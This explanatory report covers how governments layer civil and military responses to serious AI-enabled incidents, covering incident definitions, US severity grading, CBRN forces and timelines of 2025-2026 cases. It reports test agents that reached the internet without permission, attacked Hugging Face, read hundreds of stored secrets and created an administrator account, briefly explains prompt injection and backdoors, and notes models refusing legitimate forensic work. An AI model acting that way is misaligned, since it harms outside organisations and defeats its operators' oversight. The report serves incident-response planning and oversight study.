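# Government response to serious AI-enabled incidents: civil lead, military support and surge capacity

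## What counts as a serious AI-enabled incident, and what is a layered response?

A serious AI-enabled incident is an attack, accident or act of sabotage in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes, carries out or greatly amplifies harm beyond what the affected organisation can handle alone. Governments use a layered response, in which the company concerned acts first, and local, regional and national civil bodies, the armed forces and allied states each add help when the layer below can no longer cope. Most response systems were shaped by emergencies such as floods, explosions and chemical releases, which have a location and usually a visible start. Governments later applied the same model to cyberattacks and are now applying it to AI.

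The definition sets two tests, one for the part AI plays and one for the scale of the harm. A shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy fails the scale test, because the shop can fix the problem itself. A fraudster using a chatbot to polish one deceptive email probably fails the test of AI's role, since he could have written the email without it. If the same fraudster sets AI systems to break into two hundred company networks overnight, the event passes both tests. The phrase "greatly amplifies" leaves wide room for judgement, and officials will often have to decide whether it applies before they know much about the incident.

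### Attack, uninstructed action and failure

In the most familiar kind of incident, a person uses AI to carry out an attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a slide deck for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the US standards agency), gives the example of a state that runs offensive cyber operations by splitting the work across several accounts with an AI provider. The AI system does as its user directs, so there is a culprit with a motive, whom investigators can in principle find and governments can try to deter.

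Neither has to exist when an AI agent acts without instruction. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions towards a goal by itself, such as running programs or sending messages. In 2026 the US developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. Nobody had ordered an attack on those organisations, and they had no part in the tests.

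In the remaining kind of incident, an AI system inside an essential service fails or is sabotaged. Suppose a grid operator uses AI to forecast demand and switch supply, and after a software update the system misjudges the load and cuts power to a region's hospitals. A saboteur could cause the same blackout by corrupting the data the system depends on. The exposure is growing because organisations are increasingly building AI agents into mission-critical environments. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, published guidance on these agents in May 2026 with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

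An incident's classification can change as facts come in. The hospitals in the example lose power and have the same first needs whether the cause is a bad update, a saboteur or an agent that exceeded its task. The second step depends on the cause. A faulty update calls for an engineer, sabotage calls for both an engineer and an investigator, and a runaway agent calls for whoever can switch it off.

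### The definitions in use

In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Trump told executive agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI and that agencies need not revise older documents. An "SI incident" in a US document is therefore an AI incident, and need not involve "superintelligence" as researchers generally use the word, for a system far more capable than any human being.

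NIST's work on definitions goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine. At the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on the AI system itself, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. Their working definition, borrowed from a playbook by CISA's partnership with industry, covers any unlawful event that damages or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the information they hold. An "AI-induced incident" is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm in some other way. Examples include attacks by the state hackers described above, a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon, hallucinations (confident false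 output) and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

The second category is broad enough to include both a chatbot that flatters a user's delusions and a failure in the power supply, so Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST might limit it to harms to national security and public safety. It is also less settled than the first. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the road map that followed in November 2026, in which NIST was considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents for its standard response guide and only a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, with no deadline for either. Workshop participants had asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, but they do not yet have them.

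A narrower term arrived in October 2026 with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service.) The three agencies define a control incident by these elements:

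- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, by which the operator limits the task or keeps it under human oversight.

A near-miss is an event that falls short of this but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The definition does not require outside harm or a computer break-in. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission can cause a control incident. The agencies distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to.

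Most control incidents will therefore not be serious AI-enabled incidents. In the TechRadar piece, the Mitiga co-founder counted roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. He put the likely total above 80 by his own tally and found that about half had reached an outside party. His company sells security services and nobody has checked the higher figure, but even on his numbers many cases stayed inside the developer's own systems. The common research term "loss of control" is reserved for more severe cases. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

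When an attacker hijacks an agent, the incident does not meet the definition of a control incident. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, hiding an order in a web page or email that the agent reads and carries out as though it came from the operator. They can also use a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately built into the model. NIST, NSA and CISA count the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. According to the National Law Review, the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

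The Mitiga co-founder calls this exclusion a blind spot, and from the victim's side he has a point. A hijacked agent and a runaway one look alike at first, since both use valid credentials to do things their owner never wanted. Telling them apart requires attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an incident with enough confidence to act on it, and the evidence is often in the logs of the company that runs the agent. The distinction still matters once the cause is known, because the two need different responses. After a hijacking, investigators need to find the attacker and close the entry point. After a control incident, the operator has to check every similar agent it runs, because the same model may do the same thing elsewhere without an attacker. A government deciding in the first hour whether to send help can ignore the distinction, and the broader term "serious AI-enabled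 incident" includes both.

Applied to examples, the two sets of definitions give these results:

| Event | NIST's proposed category | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| State hackers direct AI agents against foreign networks | AI-induced (misuse) | No, the agents follow instructions |
| An agent under test attacks an outside company unprompted | AI-induced (malfunction) | Yes |
| A grid operator's AI system misjudges demand and causes a blackout | AI-induced (malfunction) | Only if an agent's uninstructed action broke the operator's limits |
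| A saboteur poisons the grid system's data | AI cybersecurity | No, an adversary caused the behaviour |
| An attacker hijacks a company's agent by prompt injection | AI cybersecurity | No, the attacker's order counts as an instruction |

### How the United States grades severity

None of these definitions includes a scale for severity. For cyber incidents, the US government has used a six-level scale since 2016, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. The level depends on the incident's likely effect on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

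| Level | Name | Expected consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect those interests |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, to the stability of government or to lives |

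An incident's level helps determine how much of the government gets involved. The draft national cyber plan, on which CISA took comments until January 2025, applies to incidents at Level 2 or above, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Incidents at Level 3 or above count as "significant".

Grading an incident at any level above Level 0 means forecasting what it will do, and officials may have little evidence in the first hours of an AI incident. Conventional monitoring can miss a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised actions, ExecutiveGov reported from the NIST workshop, and investigators can struggle to reproduce what happened because AI systems may respond differently to similar inputs. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who cannot grasp the scope of an AI incident may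 suspend far more of a system than they need to. Grading an incident too low delays help, while grading it too high can shut down working services.

The problem is smaller at Level 2, where the possibility of harm is enough for the draft plan to apply. It is greater at Level 3, where officials must judge that a demonstrable effect is likely. It grows again when one flaw or one agent affects many organisations at once, because each may see only a minor fault and grade it at Level 1. The true level becomes clear only when somebody combines the reports. The schema also lists attackers' typical aims, from defacing a website to causing physical damage, as a guide to grading. An uninstructed agent has no attacker behind it, so officials have no such aim to assess.

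NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set up severity scoring for control incidents, and mention two relevant factors: what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. Both depend more on observation than prediction, which would make them better suited to the first hours of an incident. But the agencies list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two developers could score the same event differently.

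### The layers, and who does what in them

For example, an AI system that assigns beds and ambulances across a group of hospitals might start sending patients to the wrong places. The first layer of the response is the affected company or public body, in this case the hospital group, which takes the system offline, goes back to paper and calls its supplier. Local services come next, and the city's emergency managers redirect ambulances. If the trouble spreads, the regional government (a state, in the United States) moves staff and patients between cities. National civil bodies can send technical specialists and warn other hospitals that run the same software. The armed forces may lend aircraft, planners or network experts. Allies are the last layer, and might share intelligence or shut down a server on their own territory.

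In an AI incident, the first layer of the response often includes two companies. The hospital group has the patients and suffers the damage, while the supplier or the model's developer has the logs and may be the only party able to stop the system. In a control incident, the two companies may have had no previous dealings. None of the outside victims on TechRadar's list was training or testing an agent when it was hit.

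In any layered response, one body leads and the others support it. The lead agency sets priorities and answers for the whole response. Supporting agencies supply people, equipment or expertise for tasks that the lead sets. An army that puts a thousand soldiers at the disposal of a city's emergency manager is still a supporting agency, because size does not determine who leads. Armed forces ordinarily have this supporting role in a domestic emergency because, under the rule of civil lead, a civilian authority directs the response. A private company that has been attacked also keeps its own duties. Infosecurity Magazine noted that, under the draft US plan, the federal government would typically leave the company to maintain its operations and bear its losses, while federal agencies help to protect systems and pursue the attacker.

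In the usual sequence, each layer calls on the next once it can no longer cope. Each of these requests lengthens the response gap, the time between the start of serious harm and the first effective action by responders. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

How quickly a layer can act depends on what it has ready. Standing capacity is the people and equipment that a government or company keeps ready at all times, such as a duty team of incident specialists, and it costs money even when there are no incidents. Surge capacity is what responders can add quickly and release afterwards, such as reservists or contractors. Much of it is borrowed from other organisations' standing capacity. Under mutual aid, places unaffected by an emergency send help to those affected, which works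 for floods because neighbouring regions usually aren't flooded too. Common-cause incidents, which share one source such as a software flaw or a single AI agent, tend to happen at the same time, so neighbours may need their specialists at home.

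## How do civil and military responders share the work in a mass-casualty emergency?

A mass-casualty emergency is an event, such as an explosion or a chemical release, that kills or injures more people than local services can handle. In the US, the layered response begins with the city's own responders and follows the National Response Framework, the federal guide to disasters of every kind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises this response in *Defense Civil Support* (2016).

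In a hypothetical case, a freight train derails in a large city at eight on a weekday morning. One tank car splits and leaks a toxic liquid, and the vapour drifts towards a commuter station. Another car brings down part of an apartment block. Several hundred people are struggling to breathe, many have the liquid on their clothes, and some residents are trapped. Nobody knows yet whether the derailment was an accident or sabotage. The local fire service responds first, and the railway's dispatcher can tell the city what the tank car was carrying.

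### The incident commander and the state

The first fire officer to arrive becomes the incident commander and hands over when a better-qualified officer gets there. The post belongs to the incident command system, a standard way of organising responders. Californian fire services developed it after the wildfires of 1970, and the federal government made it part of a national standard in 2004. Below the commander are four sections:

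- Operations does the work at the scene, such as rescue, decontamination and evacuation.
- Planning tracks the situation and prepares the plan for the next shift.
- Logistics finds supplies, transport and radios.
- Finance and administration records costs and contracts.

Each supervisor directs about five people or teams. When more responders arrive, the commander adds another level of supervisors, so the same structure can grow from the crews of two fire engines to a thousand people. Responders work in fixed periods, often of 12 hours, each with its own written plan.

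Several agencies may have legal responsibilities at the same scene. The fire service wants to wash people quickly, the police want to close roads, and the health department has to find hospital beds. Their senior officers can form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives and one plan, while each agency keeps authority over its own staff. If sabotage is possible, the FBI also needs to collect evidence that rescuers might wash away. EIN Presswire's *10th Civil Support Team, FBI hone response skills* (2026) describes a May 2026 exercise in Washington State in which a National Guard team practised identifying the hazard while FBI specialists practised collecting evidence. The Guard team's commander said a real attack of this kind is "also a federal crime scene".

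The city calls first on neighbouring fire and ambulance services under mutual aid. When those run short, it asks the state's emergency management agency, which acts for the governor. The governor can send state specialists and call out the state's National Guard, a military reserve made up mostly of part-time members. Guard members can serve in three legal positions, which GAO distinguishes by who pays and who commands:

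| Status | Who pays | Who commands |
|---|---|---|
| State Active Duty | The state | The governor |
| Title 32 | The federal government | The governor |
| Title 10 | The federal government | The President and the defence secretary |

Titles 10 and 32 are parts of the US Code, the collection of federal laws. At the derailment, Guard members would normally serve on state active duty or under Title 32, and in either case they would answer to the governor. The governor can also borrow people and equipment from other states through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, a standing agreement that settles questions such as repayment and legal liability in advance.

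### The governor's request and the military's mission

Large-scale federal help usually depends on the Stafford Act of 1988. The governor asks the President, through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to declare a major disaster or an emergency, and has to show that an effective response is beyond the state's and the city's capabilities. A major disaster has to be a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An emergency is any situation in which the President decides that state and local efforts need federal help to save lives or protect property and public health.

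A toxic leak without a fire or explosion fits the second category better. President Obama declared an emergency in West Virginia in January 2014 after a chemical spill contaminated the tap water of about 300,000 people. An emergency declaration brings less money than a major disaster declaration. Federal spending is limited to $5 million per emergency, although the President can exceed that if lives, property or public health remain at risk.

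The President can act without a governor's request when the federal government has the main responsibility for the response. President Clinton did so on the day of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which destroyed a federal office building. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can also send its on-scene coordinators to chemical spills without a Stafford Act declaration, under a separate national plan for oil and hazardous substances.

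Once the President has signed, FEMA coordinates the federal agencies. Suppose the incident commander now needs to decontaminate a thousand more people than the city and state can handle. The request for military help goes through these steps:

1. The incident commander describes the need, preferably as a task to be done, without naming a particular military unit.
2. The state emergency agency looks for help within the state, from other states and from contractors, and passes any remaining need to FEMA.
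3. FEMA checks whether a civilian federal agency can do the job. If the military is the best source, FEMA writes a mission assignment, a work order that sets out the task, a spending limit and an end date.
4. A defence coordinating officer, a senior officer whom the Army stations with each of FEMA's ten regions, reviews the order and forwards it to the Pentagon.
5. Defence officials assess the request for legality, lethality (the chance that troops will use or face deadly force), risk, cost, appropriateness and its effect on military readiness.
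6. The defence secretary approves it, the Joint Staff issues an order, and US Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for North America, sends the units.

The troops take their tasks from civilian authorities and their orders from their own officers. The incident commander can ask a military decontamination team to set up outside the station, but cannot discipline its members or send them to another city. When the city no longer needs the troops, FEMA closes the mission assignment and Northern Command releases them.

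The scene may have two military chains of command, one leading to the governor and the other to the President. A dual-status commander can link them because, according to GAO, this officer has authority over both the Guard forces under state control and the active-duty forces under federal control. The two chains stay legally separate, but civilian leaders deal with one officer.

### The US rules that keep civilians in charge

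The Pentagon calls this work defence support of civil authorities and governs it under a standing directive. Joint Task Force Civil Support (2022), the military headquarters that would command federal troops at a chemical or nuclear disaster, says it always acts in support of civil authorities in domestic settings. In a later briefing, it stresses that the military helps civilian first responders only when a state has asked and the defence secretary has approved.

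The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. Federal soldiers at the derailment may carry stretchers, search rubble and wash the injured, but they may not arrest looters or search homes for a saboteur. The Act does not restrict Guard members under a governor's command, so the governor can assign them to police roadblocks if state law permits.

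Congress has made exceptions. The Insurrection Act allows the President to use troops against serious unrest or obstruction of the law. Another statute lets the Attorney General ask for military help in enforcing the bans on chemical and biological weapons during an emergency. Under that statute, troops may make arrests or take a direct part in searches only if this is necessary for the immediate protection of life and civilian officers cannot do it.

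Immediate response authority allows a local military commander to send help without waiting for approval through the request chain. It applies when a civil authority asks for help, conditions are serious and there is no time to consult superiors. The help must be meant to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great damage to property. A base a few miles from the derailment, for example, could have ambulances on the road at half past eight after a call from the fire chief. The commander may send only what is nearby, and must report the decision up the chain and reassess it within 72 hours. The troops gain no power to compel civilians.

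Civilian agencies lead disaster relief, but the Pentagon leads homeland defence, which means protecting US territory against external threats. Civilian agencies may support the Pentagon in that mission, according to the Reserve Forces Policy Board's *Reserve Component Support for Homeland Defense Report* of July 2024. If a foreign state had caused the derailment, both missions could be under way at once. The governor might want Guard members at the station while the Pentagon wanted the same people to protect a port. The board, which advises the defence secretary, found that many state and local governments know little or nothing about how homeland defence could reduce the number of Guard members available to them.

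### The British rules

The British system of military aid to the civil authorities also gives the armed forces a supporting role, with fewer layers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 places the main planning duties on the police, fire and ambulance services, local councils and health bodies, and none on the armed forces. If the same tank car split in a British city, the police would normally coordinate the response through a group of senior officers from each service. A regional military liaison officer would advise them on what the forces could offer. A request for military help would then go through a civilian government department to the Ministry of Defence, where a minister would normally have to approve it.

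Government policy allows military help only when there is a definite need and a clear task, and the civil authorities have ruled out other options such as mutual aid and commercial suppliers. The civil authorities must also either lack a capability that would be unreasonable or too expensive to develop, or have the capability but be unable to deploy enough of it in time. The requesting body normally pays. When life is in danger, the ministry can waive the charge, and a local commander can act before a minister has approved, much as an American commander can.

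Britain's legal basis for using troops on civilian work is the Emergency Powers Act 1964, which lets the Defence Council, the Ministry of Defence's senior body, assign them to "urgent work of national importance". Britain has no close equivalent of the US Posse Comitatus Act. Civilian control depends more on ministerial approval and on the principle that soldiers helping at a disaster have no greater powers than other citizens.

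After the nerve-agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, counter-terrorism police led the investigation and asked for military help. About 180 service personnel helped to remove contaminated vehicles and objects. With a few exceptions, such as bomb disposal, the UK Ministry of Defence does not maintain forces specifically for domestic emergencies, whereas the United States does so on a large scale.

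### The US force for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies

The US military responds to these emergencies through the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) Response Enterprise, which combines state National Guard units with federal units assigned to Northern Command. The U.S. Army's *CBRN Response Enterprise (CRE)* (2020) charts every tier on one page. The National Guard's *CERFP Fact Sheet* (November 2025) gives the same number and size of units for the second tier. The newest figures for the main federal force come from the U.S. Army's *Army engineers validate homeland emergency response capability* (2026) and the caption to Smith's official photograph in *Defense CBRNE Response Force Training Exercise* (2026).

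| Tier | Units and people | Usual control | Main tasks | Required time after notification or request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil support team | 57 teams of 22 (1,254) | Governor | Detect and identify the substance, assess the hazard | Ready to leave within 3 hours |
| Enhanced force package (CERFP) | 17 units of 208 (3,536) | Governor | Search and rescue, decontamination, emergency medicine, recovery of the dead | Ready to leave within 6 hours |
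| Homeland response force | 10 units of 574 (5,740) | Governor | The same tasks, plus command of other Guard teams | Respond within 6 to 12 hours |
| Defense CBRN Response Force | One force of about 5,200 | President and defence secretary | Hazard survey, rescue, mass decontamination, medical care | Up to 5,000 people deployed within 24 hours |
| Federal command and control element | One force of 1,500 | President and defence secretary | Command, rescue, decontamination, medical care, logistics, engineering | Ready to leave within 96 hours |

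The hours are not all directly comparable. For the civil support teams, the enhanced force packages and the federal command element, the Army's chart gives the time by which a unit must be prepared to deploy, so travel time is extra. GAO is the source for the homeland response force's 6 to 12 hours, and it also gives a slightly larger authorised strength of 583 people per unit. The online text of the National Guard's fact sheet requires an enhanced force package to respond within "36 hours", which is almost certainly "3-6 hours" with the hyphen missing.

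The 24-hour figure for the main federal force is also somewhat uncertain. When the Pentagon created the force in 2011, the trade journal DomPrep reported that 2,100 people were to respond within 24 hours and the other 3,100 within 48. The Army now says that up to 5,000 would respond within 24 hours. It may have shortened the requirement, or its article may have simplified the plan.

A civil support team would reach the derailment early because its members serve full time. They would identify the liquid, estimate where the vapour was heading and advise the incident commander. Officials can also position these teams ahead of a known risk. Danfelt (2026), in *Equipped with CBRN IEW Capabilities, National Guard Secures Multiple U.S. Stadiums*, reports that the teams stood ready to support civil agencies during the 2026 football World Cup.

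The enhanced force package adds 208 people from existing Guard units, including a chemical company and an Air National Guard medical group. They would shore up the apartment block, bring out the trapped, set up washing lanes for people who can walk and people who cannot, and sort patients by urgency. *Massachusetts National Guard conducts CBRN Task Force joint training exercise* (2026), an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a task force of the same size and type that works in 12-hour periods and can support itself for up to five days. Each FEMA region also has a homeland response force, with similar skills and a headquarters that can direct several packages at once.

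The federal force does much the same work on a larger scale. Its February 2026 exercise, reported in DVIDS's *Training for the Unthinkable*, began with specialists measuring contamination and marking safe zones. Engineers then rescued people from damaged structures, and other soldiers decontaminated those rescued and passed them to a medical company. Joint Task Force Civil Support would command these troops with a permanent staff of more than 160, but the force is spread over 30 bases, according to the National Guard. Most of its soldiers train for this work in addition to their other jobs.

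Suppose the state alerts its Guard units at 08:30 and the defence secretary approves the request for federal troops at 14:00. The civil support team must be ready to leave by 11:30 and the enhanced force package by 14:30. The homeland response force should respond between 14:30 and 20:30. The main federal force has until 14:00 the next day, 30 hours after the leak began. If the governor's request or the Pentagon's review takes longer, the main federal force's deadline is delayed by the same amount.

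### Whether the units can meet the deadlines

GAO's audits have mostly examined whether units have the people, training and equipment they need, which is weaker evidence of readiness than a timed deployment. The civil support teams did best in these audits. In 2006 GAO found them generally organised and prepared for their mission, despite management problems that the Pentagon later addressed.

The part-time units did worse in GAO's *Homeland Defense and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2011). GAO surveyed the Guard commanders of all 17 states with an enhanced force package, interviewed representatives of every package and watched five exercises. Officials said the units still had difficulty keeping enough people trained for the specialised tasks. Some radios could not connect with those of the fire and police services the units were meant to help. Some packages drew members from another state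 without the necessary agreements. Any of these problems could delay a unit or make it less useful on arrival.

By June 2016 the Pentagon had carried out 10 of GAO's 11 recommendations. In an audit that year, GAO reported that the National Guard considered all ten homeland response forces ready, but GAO relied on the Guard's own evaluations rather than testing the units itself. Six of the ten commanders wanted to train 10 to 30 percent more people than their authorised strength, to cover turnover and members unfit to deploy. About half the forces had exercised with federal CBRN troops in the previous three years. GAO concluded that their readiness would not be entirely known until a whole force had deployed to a real CBRN incident. The nearest case was in 2014, when part of the Washington State force deployed to a landslide.

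The federal force has even less of a record. An undated Federal News Network article, *Although it's never had to deploy, DoD's CBRN task force is national 'insurance policy'*, reported that it had never deployed. Its headquarters has practised supporting civilians during hurricanes, wildfires and the COVID-19 pandemic, but those operations did not test the requirement to deploy thousands of troops within 24 hours. Vibrant Response, the annual national exercise, is a command-post exercise, and no aircraft flew in the 2026 edition, according to DVIDS's *NY Army Guard aviation brigade hones domestic response readiness* (2026). Staff practised decisions and communications but did not move 5,000 people and their vehicles across the country.

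The published times are therefore best read as requirements. The three-hour time for the civil support teams is the most believable, because their members are already on duty. The times for the larger Guard units depend on how quickly part-time members can leave their jobs and collect their equipment.

### What the design takes for granted

The system is designed for emergencies with a scene, where the incident commander can set up a command post, mark a danger zone and count the injured. The derailment creates a scene within minutes. A biological attack may not, since the first sign could be patients with similar symptoms at several hospitals days after the release. The military force's remit includes biological agents, but its rescue and decontamination teams are much better suited to an explosion or a chemical leak.

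Planners also expect to know where to send help. Joint Task Force Civil Support notes that since September 2001 planning has centred on a single 10-kiloton nuclear device exploding at ground level, or several similar ones. The location of such an explosion would be obvious. Spreading 57 small teams and 27 larger Guard units around the country shortens the average journey, and a federal force can follow once officials have chosen a destination. That choice is harder when several cities report trouble.

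The deadlines make sense only if some casualties can still be saved hours later. People trapped in a damaged building may survive for a day or more, and after a nuclear explosion people would need rescue, decontamination and treatment for days. A fast-acting poison leaves much less time. For many of the worst-affected people at the station, survival would depend on what the fire service, paramedics and hospitals did in the first hour. Troops arriving that night would be too late for much of the life-saving work, but they could still search the apartment block, relieve exhausted crews and recover the dead.

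Finally, the system relies on help from neighbours that the emergency has not touched. This often works well. After Hurricane Milton in October 2024, 21,000 Guard members from 43 states helped with the relief effort, according to the National Guard chief's Senate testimony, *2027 Posture Statement* (Nordhaus, 2026). But a shared reserve can run down quickly. GAO found that by 1 November, after Helene and Milton, FEMA had only 4 percent of its incident management staff free to deploy elsewhere. The EPA relies on 210 to 260 on-scene coordinators nationwide, and sending them to disasters created backlogs in their regular work. FEMA has since cut its workforce without first working out how many people it needs, according to GAO findings reported in HSToday's *GAO*.

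In a war, the armed forces might not be available as a reserve for civil emergencies. In *Contested Deployment*, Tussing, Powell and colleagues (2022) expect an enemy to disrupt ports, roads and bases inside the United States to stop troops from leaving for the front. The Army would then need help from the same state and local services that rely on it in a disaster.

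## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 noticed, explained and reported?

The deadlines for the US military's CBRN units start when someone notifies them or asks for their help. In the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, the longest delays came before that point. Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, took about two days to notice agents inside its systems, and another week passed before anyone knew whose agents they were. An intrusion into an Australian government portal went unnoticed for at least six weeks, and the government learned of it only after 84 days.

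Three incidents have published dates for most stages. In 2025 hackers used Anthropic's Claude models to run most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent also entered a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The spying campaign was deliberate misuse, while the two OpenAI cases were control incidents.

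The dates for the spying campaign come from Anthropic's November 2025 report. The dates for the July attack come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives the main dates for the Medicare case. Day 0 is the day the harm began.

| Stage | Spying campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
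|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | Unclear | 11 July (day 0) | 18 June (day 0) |
| Detection | Mid-September, by Anthropic | About 13 July (day 2), by Hugging Face | August (days 44–74), by OpenAI |
| Containment | Over about ten days, by Anthropic | 13 July (day 2), by Hugging Face; 19–29 July (days 8–18), by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Source identified | By November, by Anthropic | 20 July (day 9), by OpenAI with Hugging Face's help | August (days 44–74), by OpenAI |
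| Notice to government | During the same ten days, by Anthropic | By 16 July (day 5), by Hugging Face | 10 September (day 84), by OpenAI |
| Publication | 13 November, by Anthropic | 16 July (day 5), by Hugging Face; 21 July (day 10), by OpenAI | Late September (about day 100), by Australia's prime minister |

None of these incidents was a mass-casualty emergency or a national outage. Either would probably be noticed sooner, because patients would arrive at hospitals or the power would fail, so the dates are a poor guide to how long such an event would stay hidden. They are a better guide to intrusions that cause no visible damage. Both OpenAI cases arose in the company's own training and testing, where it had extensive logs to search once it started looking. A criminal running similar agents would have no reason to search his logs or email the victim. The table also leaves out any incident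 that nobody has found.

### Hugging Face noticed the attack within days

The attack has two possible starting times. Hugging Face's report of 27 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), traced the first related action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still working through other parties' systems. OpenAI's report dates the first confirmed leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. The agents therefore had access to Hugging Face's systems for roughly 58 hours.

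On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced alerts during the attack, but their priority was set too low and nobody connected them in time. The weekend may have added to the delay, as about two-thirds of the 17,600 actions that investigators later recovered took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

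Hugging Face quickly worked out what had happened once it knew of the attack. It used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines.

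Hugging Face could not tell from any of this whose agents they were. Its disclosure on 16 July correctly described an autonomous AI system carrying out thousands of actions, but the company did not know which model the system used. As far as it knew, the agents could have belonged to a criminal, a foreign state or another technology company.

### OpenAI had earlier warnings

Some of the missing evidence was in OpenAI's own systems, where staff had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led responders to a serious compromise of the software store that the agents used. They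 took the store offline and repaired it, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

These alerts concerned OpenAI's internal systems and came before the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. Stopping the tests on 27 June might have prevented the attack, which began two weeks later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

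OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity by agents inside the company's own network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account for themselves.

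On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the source within a day of comparing it. By then, nine days had passed since the first leak and seven since the last recorded action.

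In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the August report, however, the alert of 19 July came almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned later activity that OpenAI says played no part in that attack. Without this later activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its own agents.

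Containment continued after the tests were stopped. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. Hugging Face had closed off its own systems more than two weeks earlier but could not switch off the agents at their source.

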